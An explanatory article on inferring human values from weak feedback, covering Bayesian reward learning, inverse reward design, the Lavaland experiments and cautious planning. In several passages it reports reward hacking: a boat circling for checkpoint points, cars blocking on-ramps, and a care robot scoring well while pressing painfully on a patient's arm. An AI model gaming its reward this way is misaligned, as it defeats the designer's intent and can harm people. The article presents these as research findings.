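# Learning human values from sparse, delayed or indirect feedback: what inverse reward design and related methods can and cannot infer

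## Values, rewards and three ways in which feedback is weak

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from evidence such as their actions, their choices between two options, their statements and the goals they write down. Researchers took it up because goals are hard to write down directly. Nobody has a ready formula for a well-scrambled egg, for example, and a formula that covers every case its designer thought of may still reward a terrible outcome in a case the designer missed. Economists have long worked on much the same problem, estimating people's preferences from the choices they make over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers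 fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Route choice is an easy case, though, because trips are plentiful, each ends within hours, and drivers choose directly among roads. Much of what people value leaves weaker evidence. A software assistant that plans a woman's meals, for example, gets sparse, delayed and indirect feedback. She comments on a dinner once every couple of weeks, and the food's effects on her health show up at a check-up months later. Most mornings there are leftovers in the fridge, but she put them there because she had finished eating, not to send a message. What the assistant can infer about her values from this evidence depends on a framework that all the methods share.

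### Environments, rewards and what a reward leaves out

The assistant acts in an *environment*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition rules that give the probability of each next state after each action. Here a state might record what is in the fridge, what she has eaten lately and how healthy she is, and an action is a menu for tonight. The transition rules cover how groceries get used up and how her body responds. Nothing in the environment marks any state as good or bad. A *trajectory*, usually written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the environment.

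A *reward function* r adds the good and bad. It attaches a number to each step, and the *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of those numbers:

r(ξ) = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. Small changes in γ matter a lot over long stretches. With γ = 0.99 per day, a health benefit 180 days away counts for about a sixth of its size; with γ = 0.95, for about a ten-thousandth.

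The *true reward* is the function that scores outcomes as the person values them, and nobody observes it directly. A *proxy reward* is one that a designer writes down, such as "a point for every gram of protein, minus a point for every euro", and it may differ from the true reward. Even the true reward is a simplification of the person's values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe natural preferences that no reward function can express. A plausible example is someone who would accept no added risk of an allergic reaction for any gain in flavour, because in a weighted sum of the two, a large enough gain in flavour would outweigh the risk.

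### Inference as Bayes' rule

The assistant starts with a set of candidate true rewards and a *prior*, P(r), the probability of each candidate before any evidence comes in. It also needs a *choice model*: a rule that links what a person values to what she does, says or writes, and so fixes how probable a piece of feedback c would be if r were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate once the evidence is in:

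P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′)

with the sum running over all candidates r′.

Most work on reward learning uses the *Boltzmann-rational* model of human choice or a close variant of it. In this model, a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's value), so better options are more likely but never certain. The constant β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option.

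Suppose the assistant considers only two candidate reward functions and starts with an even prior. Under one, a fish dinner is worth 1 and a bean dinner 0; under the other, the values are reversed. She picks the fish. With β = 1, that pick has probability 0.73 if she prefers fish and 0.27 if she prefers beans, so the posterior probability that she prefers fish is 0.73. A second pick of fish raises it to 0.88. With β = 3, a single pick raises it to 0.95, and with β = 0, no number of picks moves it from 0.5. These differences come entirely from the assumption about how reliably she picks what she likes.

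Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann model for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the ways such a person might choose, the Boltzmann formula is the most random (it has the maximum entropy), and a wider margin means a lower β. Economists reach the same formula by assuming, as Rawat and Rust explain, that the person always picks what is best for her, but her choices look random because the observer cannot see some of her reasons. The two explanations fit the same data but imply different things about what she values. Under the first, an unexpected bean dinner was a mistake that a good assistant would help her avoid, whereas under the second it was exactly what she wanted that evening.

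Bayes' rule takes only simple arithmetic with two candidate rewards, but with a realistic range of candidates the sum in the denominator is infeasible to compute. Programs therefore either approximate the posterior or keep only the best-fitting reward. Keeping only the best-fitting reward discards the information about how uncertain the inference is.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

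Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high return. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy (a rule for what to do in each state) is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is equally good under it. To choose within the set, they required the demonstrated behaviour to outperform the alternatives by a margin.

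Real demonstrators don't supply such clear winners. They waver, they sometimes do worse than they could, and they care about things that the modeller left out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave every trajectory some probability:

P(ξ | r) ∝ exp(r(ξ))

The reward here is a weighted sum of features, such as distance or time on motorways for a driver. Many distributions over routes would match the demonstrator's average on each feature, and the formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond that match. Ziebart and colleagues tried it on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It suits environments in which each action has one certain result. When results depend on chance, it is biased towards risk-seeking behaviour, because it does not distinguish randomness in the world from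 randomness in the person's choices. A later version by Ziebart and others separates the two.

How much it matters that many rewards explain the same behaviour depends on what the reward is for. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that its algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. That is probably enough for a machine that only has to copy the expert. Skalse and Abate distinguish this use from trying to find out what a person really wants, where the inferred reward itself has to be right. The meal assistant is in the second, harder case because it will eventually have to plan for a new job, shop or diagnosis, for which she has given no demonstrations.

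Comparisons ask less of the person. She looks at two trajectories, say two weekly menus, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, gives the probability of her answer:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | r) = exp(β·r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β·r(ξ₁)) + exp(β·r(ξ₂))]

The probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is one half when the returns are equal, and with β = 1 the better option has a probability of 0.88 when they differ by 2, whether the menus are both delicious or both barely edible. A comparison therefore gives no information about anything the two options share. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and chooses the path around. That choice rules out every reward function on which treading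 on the rug is good, but leaves open whether reaching the far side is worth anything, because both paths get there. A demonstration of the same walk rules out more, because the demonstrator could also have taken many paths that never reach the far side.

### Feedback as a choice among options

The two formulas have the same build: the exponential of what the person chose, over the sum of exponentials of what she could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues propose that many kinds of feedback fit this build, once the modeller has supplied two things. One is the set C of options from which the person chose, whether or not anybody ever listed them. The other is a *grounding*, ψ, which translates each option into the trajectories it stands for, because a reward function can score a trajectory but cannot score a sentence or the push of a button. Then

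P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r(ψ(c)) is the expected return of the trajectories that c stands for and the sum runs over the options c′ in C. They call feedback of this kind a *reward-rational choice*.

For a comparison there is hardly anything to supply. The options are the two menus on the screen, and each stands for itself.

With a demonstration, each option again stands for itself, but the set of options is now every way she could have cooked that week, and nobody has written it out. Although this is convenient because the person does the searching, the modeller may assume the wrong set. If her shop sells no fresh fish, a week without fish is no evidence of whether she likes it, but an assistant that counts fish among her options will conclude that she doesn't.

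A written reward is a choice among all the reward functions the designer might have written, each of which stands for the behaviour it would produce in the environment the designer had in mind. Writing "cheap and high in protein" is evidence that menus planned on that basis would suit her *in that environment*, with the ingredients and prices the designer had in mind. This is the idea behind *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017).

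The recipe is most useful where the feedback hardly looks like a choice. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the act compares two trajectories, one where the robot stops and one where it finishes what it was doing. The robot can learn from that comparison for next time. Similarly, an empty plate complies with the instruction "no fish tonight", but somebody who wanted no dinner would have said so. A model that includes the other things she might have said therefore treats the empty plate as unlikely to be what she wanted.

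If pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, the probability of all of them under a candidate reward is the product of their separate probabilities. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) use this in *MAVRL* to learn one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together, and find that the combination beats any single type. They argue that each type leaves a different gap. Demonstrations constrain the reward only along the paths the expert took, ratings rank trajectories without measuring how much better one is than another, and a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been right. However, they used simulated feedback, and people's feedback isn't always independent in this way. For example, a woman may complain about Monday's soup and leave most of Tuesday's curry because she has a cold, and the product would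 treat these as two separate pieces of evidence about her taste.

Reward-rational choice is a way of modelling people, not a discovery about them. With enough freedom in picking the options and the grounding, a modeller can describe almost any behaviour as a nearly rational choice of something. The substantive assumptions are therefore those picks and the value of β. Jeon and colleagues concede that some kinds of feedback won't fit the framework, and they warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

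### Sparse, delayed and indirect feedback

The assistant plans three meals a day, or 42 a fortnight, and she comments on one of them. This feedback is *sparse*, meaning that it covers few of the things the agent does. Feedback is also sparse when one label covers many steps. If she says "That was a good week", she is judging 21 meals together, and she may have loved one dinner and put up with the rest.

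*Delayed* feedback arrives after the agent has had to act again. If the check-up comes after six months, the assistant will have planned more than 500 meals before anyone sees the cholesterol result, because she has to eat in the meantime. The result reflects the combined effect of all those meals, along with her stress, her running and the winter. Because the reading is not a choice she made, the assistant can use it alone to learn about the effects of its menus, but can learn hardly anything about her values. What she does when she hears the result is evidence of how much she would give up for a lower reading.

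The leftovers are *indirect* feedback, which is evidence of what people value found in things they did for other purposes, or in the effects of those things. Jeon and colleagues describe it as information that people "leak". It is plentiful, and here it is available by the next morning without anyone having to ask. It is weak because its interpretation depends on the choice model. Half a pot of lentil stew in the fridge may mean that she disliked it, that the recipe was for four, or that she liked it so much that she saved some for lunch.

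One piece of evidence can be weak in more than one of these ways. The check-up is sparse as well as delayed, and a new jar of antacid tablets on the shelf would be indirect and delayed.

### Why the inference fails

Sometimes the assistant has *too little data*. The posterior is still spread over many candidates after three comments, but would have narrowed to the right one after three hundred. This is the benign case, because more of the same evidence fixes it.

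Other data *could never settle the question*, in any quantity. Suppose that all the low-salt dinners the assistant has ever offered were also the cheap ones. One candidate reward has her avoiding salt, another has her saving money, and both give the same probability to every choice she makes. Bayes' rule for the odds between two candidates is

P(r₁ | c) / P(r₂ | c) = [P(c | r₁) / P(c | r₂)] × [P(r₁) / P(r₂)]

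and the first factor on the right is always 1. After a thousand dinners the odds are exactly what the prior made them. The true reward is then only *partially identifiable*: a set of candidates remains, here a set of two. That does no harm as long as cheap and low-salt go together. It starts to matter on the day she gets a raise, because one candidate now recommends the expensive salted ham and the other doesn't. A thousand more dinners of the old kind would be no help, whereas a single question about a dear, unsalted dish would be.

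The most troublesome failure is a *wrong choice model*, or misspecification. Suppose the assistant assumes that a person who dislikes lentils leaves some on 80 percent of evenings, and a person who likes them does so on 30 percent. This person likes lentils, but her portions are too big, so she leaves some on 80 percent of evenings whatever the dish. If the assistant starts with even odds and sees leftovers at eight of ten lentil dinners, it calculates odds of about 209 to 1 that she dislikes lentils. After twenty dinners at the same rate, the odds exceed 40,000 to 1. More data makes the assistant more confident in the wrong conclusion. Skalse and Abate expect no realistic model of human choice to be entirely free of such errors, which leaves open how large an error the inference can tolerate.

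Correcting the choice model would not show whether she likes lentils either. Under the correct model, leftovers are equally likely whether or not she likes lentils, so those mornings provide no evidence and the odds return to even. The assistant would need another kind of evidence, such as a comparison.

In the first two failures, the posterior stays wide, which warns the assistant if it has kept the full posterior. The assistant gets no such warning with the lentils, and checking the model against the data finds no problem either. The assistant assumes that someone who dislikes lentils will leave some on eight evenings in ten, and the leftovers in the fridge match that rate. If she left some of all the other dishes just as often, the assistant might have doubts, unless it concluded that she dislikes everything.

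## Inverse reward design: a written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind and checks the result in those situations, so the function may not capture what she wants in others. Ordinary reinforcement learning still treats it as a complete statement of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer who builds a robot to cross dirt paths and lawns. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass where it can, and it does what she hoped. If the robot is then used somewhere with lava, it may drive straight through, because her formula has no penalty for lava.

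The designer's reward formula worked on lawns. A formula with a huge penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour everywhere she tested the robot, so her choice of formula is no evidence about lava. Inverse reward design lets a robot that knows where she tested it infer this, by treating the written reward as evidence about the true one.

### The designer's problem and the robot's

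The method starts with a designer who has a true reward in mind. She also has an environment M in which she expects the robot to work, a set of proxies she could write down, and some idea of how the robot will behave under each. Her *reward design problem*, a formulation that goes back to Satinder Singh and others, is to choose the proxy whose behaviour scores highest on the true reward. Only the behaviour counts, so an excellent proxy can look nothing like the true reward. Singh's group was concerned with robots of limited ability, since a robot that plans badly may serve its designer better when given a reward that differs from what she cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are concerned instead with a designer who makes mistakes.

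The robot is given M, the proxy the designer wrote and the set of proxies she could have written, and it has to infer the true reward. The inference assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy that produces better behaviour in the training environment, as scored by the true reward.

To make this exact, they write every reward as a weighted sum of features, so that a trajectory's return is w·φ. Here φ lists the feature counts, such as steps taken and grass cells crossed, and w lists the weights. Let w̃ stand for the proxy's weights, and φ̃ for the average feature counts the robot would run up in M if it acted on them. A designer whose true weights are w then writes w̃ with probability

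P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written, each with the feature counts that it would produce. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, and β now measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) · P(w)

The proxy's weights enter the right-hand side only through φ̃, so the robot learns from them only through the behaviour they produce in M.

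### Grass and lava

Suppose that each step reduces the reward by 0.5 and that the training map offers two ways to the target. A detour takes 6 steps and touches no grass, while a direct path takes 4 steps and crosses 2 cells of grass. The designer can write a grass weight of −2 or 0, and she writes −2. Her true weight is also one of these two. The robot always takes the best path for its proxy (a simplification, since Hadfield-Menell's group model a robot that only tends towards good paths). It takes the detour under a weight of −2 and the direct path under 0, so her choice of proxy determines its path.

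| True grass weight | True return of the detour | True return of the direct path | Probability that she writes −2 (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | −6 | e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) = 0.953 |
| 0 | −3 | −2 | e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻²) = 0.269 |

With an even prior, the posterior probability that she dislikes grass is 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.269), or 0.78. This is rather modest given that she wrote down a penalty for grass, because a designer who likes grass loses only one point by taking a detour, and a designer with β = 1 often makes mistakes that small. With β = 3, the posterior would be 0.95.

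The robot learns even less from the size of the penalty. Any grass weight below −0.5 sends this robot round the lawn, so the posterior would be the same if she had chosen −20 from the options −20 and 0. If the robot also considers −20 as a possible *true* weight, the likelihood of her writing −2 is almost exactly 1 if the true weight is −20, slightly higher than the 0.953 if it is −2.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in the feature counts of every alternative proxy. Two candidates that differ only in their lava weight therefore give the reward she wrote the same probability, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior. If it initially assigned a 50% probability to lava being terrible, it still does. A robot that plans for the worst of the remaining candidates will then avoid lava.

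If she had left grass out by giving it a weight of 0, the robot would have put the probability that she doesn't mind grass at 0.94. This is because there was grass on the map, and under that proxy the robot would have driven over it where she could see. Forgetting a terrain misleads the inference when that terrain is present in training, but not when it is absent.

An agent can also learn nothing about a feature that was present in training. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a woman who sets up an agent to buy plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight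 flights because the agent never wrongly picked one. The next time it shops, it buys one. Inverse reward design avoids taking her formula literally, but it can't supply the missing preference. The agent learns only that the $7 flight was the best on that day's list, which is compatible with her hating overnight flights and with her not minding them. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the agent ask her to choose from small sets of reward functions.

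### The cost of the denominator

In the grass example, the numerator is e⁻³ for both candidates because the detour avoids grass and so earns the same reward under each. The whole shift from 0.5 to 0.78 comes from Z, which accounts for what the robot would have done under the proxy she didn't write. Without Z, the robot would learn nothing from her −2. In other problems it would do worse, favouring candidates merely because they assign high rewards to everything.

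Z is the hardest part to compute. To find the feature counts for a proxy, the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out how it would behave under that proxy. The example has two proxies, but six features with ten possible weights each would give a million, and continuous weights would turn the sum into an integral. Statisticians call such a likelihood *doubly intractable* because the sum has too many terms and each term is hard to compute. The behaviour under a proxy doesn't depend on the true reward, so the robot can plan once per proxy, store the results and reuse them for every candidate reward, as Mindermann and colleagues do. Even so, they cut their usual million candidate rewards to ten thousand to run the full inference exactly.

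Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One is to draw a random sample of proxies, plan for each, and sum over the sample. They found that including the candidate w in the sample helped, and the grass example suggests why. Suppose the sample contains only the proxy with weight 0, under which the robot crosses the lawn. For a designer who dislikes grass, the estimate of Z is then e⁻⁶, and the estimated probability of her writing −2 is e⁻³ / e⁻⁶, or about 20, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Adding the candidate's own best behaviour to the sum brings the estimate back to 0.953.

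The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃) / [Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β · P(w)

This is the posterior that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give for β demonstrations, each with feature counts φ̃. So the robot plans once, using the proxy it was given, and then treats the resulting behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the more demonstrations the robot counts. The grass example has only two paths, each the best under one proxy, so at β = 1 this gives 0.78 again. At β = 3 it gives 0.98, while the exact formula gives 0.95, because three imaginary demonstrations are somewhat stronger evidence than one choice by a more reliable designer.

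"Inverse Reward Design" treats a proxy reward as no more than a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment, so it is not surprising that a written reward reduces to imaginary demonstrations. But this means that writing a formula gives the robot little information beyond what it would get from being shown the right path.

### The Lavaland experiment

*Inverse Reward Design* tested the method in *Lavaland*, a grid on which a robot moves one cell at a time towards a target. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map was 5 percent lava and kept dirt and grass in nearly the same proportions. The paper compared a robot that took its proxy reward literally with robots that ran inverse reward design, using one of two approximations, and then planned cautiously. It measured the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava cell.

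The simplest condition was the grass-and-lava example on a larger map. The robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava never occurred in training. A second condition modelled *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The robot had two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, so a proxy that relied on one produced the same behaviour as a proxy that relied on the other, and the robot had no grounds for preferring either. On the test map, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A literal robot would head for the lava if its proxy relied on the second sensor. The robot that ran inverse reward design allowed for the true reward depending on either sensor, and went to a target on which they agreed.

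Both conditions make the method look better than it would in practice, since engineers don't usually have a ready-made feature for the thing they forgot. In the harder conditions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, without being told the terrain. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To get a proxy from these, the experimenters either fitted a linear formula directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, or trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned the values to the labels.

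With known terrain features, the robots that ran inverse reward design entered lava and fell into the two-sensor trap less often than the literal robot. The results were similar with raw observations, even though nothing in the 50 numbers was marked as lava. Many weightings of those numbers fit the training behaviour equally well, and some of them score lava very badly, so a cautious planner tends to avoid it.

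Every method did worse with the classifier. A classifier trained on only three terrains has to label lava as one of them, and on a map with several lava cells there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as a target, which attracts the literal robot. The robot running inverse reward design also has trouble because it works out its training behaviour on classified terrain, while its candidate rewards are linear in the raw numbers and classification is nonlinear. It therefore has to find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour at all, and at the same time work out how uncertain to be about that reward. Finding a match is much easier when the designer fits the proxy directly to the raw numbers.

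The results show that the inference produces uncertainty about unfamiliar terrain, and that a cautious planner can use this uncertainty. They are weaker evidence that the method can learn what a designer wants. In the conditions with known features, the experimenters drew the proxies at random, so the robot had no real trade-off between grass and distance to recover. The measure also counts only lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

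### People as reward designers

A year later, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested a variant with human designers. A designer normally looks for one reward formula that works on all her test maps, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior on one map tends to break it on another. In the variant, she writes a separate proxy for each map, and the robot multiplies the proxies' likelihoods together.

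Suppose the grass example has a second map, on which the detour takes 10 steps instead of 6. The designer writes a grass weight of 0 for this map, and the robot crosses the grass. Her two proxies contradict each other if the robot takes them literally, but they are consistent as evidence of what she wants. She accepts two extra steps to avoid two cells of grass, but not six extra steps. A true weight of −1 gives each of her choices a probability of 0.73. If −2, −1 and 0 start out equally likely, −1 ends up with a posterior probability of 0.51 and the other two with about 0.24 each.

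Ratner and colleagues had 30 people set the weights for five grid maps, and 60 people do the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, writing separate proxies took 51 percent less time than writing a joint one and led to 70 percent less *regret*, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one, on maps not used in the design. Part of the gain comes from the inference rather than the division of labour, because applying inverse reward design to the jointly written formulas also improved them in the grid worlds, though the separate proxies still did better.

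The robot also learned less from easy maps in these experiments. If many sets of weights would produce the right path, designers find one quickly, but the robot can't tell which set is true. Maps on which only a few sets work were generally harder for designers and led to lower regret.

In all these studies, participants saw the desired path on the screen and tried to reproduce it. This tests whether people can express a goal they can see, but not what happens when they overlook something, which is the problem inverse reward design was meant to solve.

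Designers also revise their rewards. An engineer working on a self-driving car, for example, may change the weights after finding a traffic situation in which the car misbehaves. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats every revision as further evidence. If a proxy has to work in several environments at once, the method sums the true returns it earns in all of them inside the exponential, and the posterior after one revision becomes the prior for the next. The robot also proposes environments in which the current reward may go wrong, rather than waiting for failures. The calculation assumes that, given the true reward, each revised reward is independent of the earlier ones. That seems doubtful when an engineer changes one weight and leaves five alone, because the robot may then count the five unchanged weights again as if she had reconsidered them.

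### What the method takes for granted

The published versions have the designer write *linear* rewards, and as a description of what designers write, this holds up well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked at how researchers had arrived at the rewards in published work on self-driving. Authors of eight publications described their process, and in all eight cases they had set up a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Language models write rewards in much the same form. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which a language model proposes a reward, trains a robot on it and revises, reports that most of the resulting programs are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. (Its abbreviation for this trial-and-error process is IRD, which elsewhere stands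 for inverse reward design.)

People's true rewards may be nonlinear even when the reward functions they write are linear. Inverse reward design allows for this because the robot needs only a prior over true rewards and some way to update it. Mindermann and colleagues inferred true rewards with hundreds of interaction terms from simulated answers to questions about linear rewards.

It matters more that the candidates include the true reward, or something close to it. In the example with two maps, a robot that considered only −2 and 0 would have ended as it began, with even odds on two wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of the three colours ranks dirt, grass, lava and target correctly. If so, no posterior over such sums can assign any probability to the true reward.

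The robot also has to know the *training environment* as the designer pictures it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that this picture may be false. They describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who has them mixed up. She writes a reward that favours the switch she believes is safe, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. Any reward that sent it to the safe state would look wrong to her. They conclude that it makes no sense to look for one true reward that holds both in her picture and in reality, and that this rules out inverse reward design. They propose that the agent instead infer which states she expects it to reach or avoid.

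The example depends on how they define a reward. In their setting it scores actions, and the agent can't act once it has reached an end state, so a reward can only favour one switch or the other. A reward that scored the end state itself would still be correct despite the mix-up, and a robot that knew about her confusion could infer such a reward from what she wrote. The objection holds against a robot that assumes her beliefs are accurate. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that her test site had a lava field with a short cut across it. It will then conclude from her silence about lava that she probably doesn't mind it, just as the earlier robot would have concluded from silence about grass.

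The exponential formula treats a designer's small errors as likelier than large ones and gives them no particular direction, though Hadfield-Menell's group acknowledge that real designers may err systematically. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues that most known cases of reward hacking come from errors in one direction, with the written reward too generous. For instance, designers underestimate how small rewards add up, and a boat in a racing game circles for ever collecting points at checkpoints. The paper also objects that inverse reward design needs a proxy that already produces nearly optimal behaviour, which the proxies in its own test problems do not. In one kind of driving task, a reward for high average speed can lead cars to block a motorway's on-ramps, because that keeps the traffic already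 on the motorway moving fast.

Their alternative keeps the written reward and adds a correction to it. People compare the robot's behaviour under the written reward with its behaviour under a safe but mediocre reference policy, and the correction is fitted to their answers. The method leaves the written reward unchanged where it already matches people's preferences. Elsewhere, it favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one. On their benchmarks this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although a Bradley–Terry simulation, not people, supplied the comparisons. Unlike inverse reward design, the method initially applies the written reward as it stands to unfamiliar terrain. The correction starts at zero, so if the designer left out a penalty for lava, the robot gives lava no penalty until a comparison involves it.

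*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives discouraging evidence on how often a written reward produces good behaviour even in its own training environment. It examines robots that scored well on the rewards supplied with standard benchmarks. Of 67 trained policies for a humanoid robot, nine earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and raters found all nine unnatural. Hand-written scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. A simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on its reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

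A designer who checked these robots by watching might well have missed such things. Raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 for the care tasks, where success depends on forces that a video doesn't show. There were only two raters, who had also written the study, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, the inference assumes that the behaviour the designer accepted was close to what she wanted, when it may only have looked right on a screen. If a language model writes the candidate rewards and an automatic score selects one, the choice is evidence about the score and only indirectly about anyone's values.

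### A reward as an utterance

People interpret one another's remarks in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that not all of them are. The sentence doesn't rule that out, but a speaker who meant all would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation. In the usual model, a literal listener takes words at their dictionary meaning, a speaker chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener infers from that choice what the speaker meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the designer corresponds to the speaker. A robot that optimises her formula as written is the literal listener, and one that runs inverse reward design is the pragmatic listener.

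Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, take the comparison in the other direction and treat ordinary sentences as proxy rewards. In their simulations an expert knows which mushrooms are good, and a learner has to pick one from a patch of three. The expert can give an instruction ("take that one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). A literal learner follows an instruction if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random, whereas it uses a description to rule out every set of weights that disagrees with it. The expert chooses her words to maximise the learner's reward in the patch in front of them plus, if she is looking further ahead, the expected reward in later patches. The number of patches she has in mind is her *horizon*, H:

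value of an utterance = reward in this patch + (H − 1) × average reward in other patches

An expert with a horizon of H = 1 often gives instructions or exaggerates, because a false description that leads the learner to the right mushroom now is as good as a true one. When H is greater than 2, she uses only descriptions. A pragmatic learner who knows her horizon can take this into account, and benefits most when the horizon is short and a literal reading of her words would generalise badly.

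A learner that doesn't know the horizon can assume the wrong one, and so err in the same way as a robot that is mistaken about where its designer tested her reward. Sumers and colleagues simulated an expert who was thinking only of the current patch of mushrooms and a learner who assumed that she was thinking further ahead. The learner took advice meant for three particular mushrooms as advice about mushrooms in general, and did worse than one that took her literally. They removed most of this risk by having the learner infer the horizon together with the rewards, though its conclusions became more cautious and it lost some of the benefit of knowing the horizon. A robot that isn't sure where its designer tested her reward could infer the training environment in the same way, but it would have to solve a new set of planning problems for each environment it considered.

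## Acting under the remaining uncertainty and asking questions

Inverse reward design leaves a robot with many candidate reward functions, but the robot can only drive one route. Suppose a map has a short route that takes 3 steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour that takes 6 steps on dirt. Each step lowers the reward by 0.5, as before. The designer's test map had no lava, so the robot still has its prior belief that a lava cell lowers the reward by 10 with probability 0.1 and doesn't affect it with probability 0.9.

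If the robot maximises expected return, it drives through the lava. The detour returns −3 under both candidates, while the short route returns −1.5 if lava is harmless and −11.5 if it isn't, which averages to −2.5. The robot would do the same if it were certain that the penalty for lava was 1. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising expected return over a posterior amounts to planning with the average candidate, which discards the uncertainty that the inference preserved. Here the average also depends entirely on the prior. The robot would have taken the detour if the prior probability of harmful lava had been above 0.15.

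### Planning for the worst candidate

Hadfield-Menell's group instead had the robot draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and pick the trajectory that does best under the worst of them:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ) ]

The short route's worst return is −11.5 and the detour's is −3, so this robot takes the detour. The probability that lava is harmful now matters only because it affects whether the sample includes a candidate with harmful lava. At a probability of 0.1, a sample of 10 candidates has a 65 percent chance of including one, and a sample of 50 has a 99.5 percent chance. At a probability of 0.001, a sample of 50 has only about a 5 percent chance. The sample size therefore determines how unlikely a danger has to be before the robot ignores it.

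The robot can take the minimum reward across the candidate reward functions once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses both lava and a swamp, and one candidate gives a penalty of 10 only for the lava, while the other gives the same penalty only for the swamp. The whole-trajectory minimum includes one penalty, because neither candidate penalises both terrains, while the step-by-step minimum includes two. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust in the group's tests. The group suspects this is because the robot works from a sample of candidates. To avoid every dangerous terrain, the whole-trajectory version needs one sampled candidate that penalises all of them, whereas the step-by-step version needs only one candidate per terrain. The step-by-step version is also easier to plan with, because the minimums at each cell together form an ordinary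 reward function.

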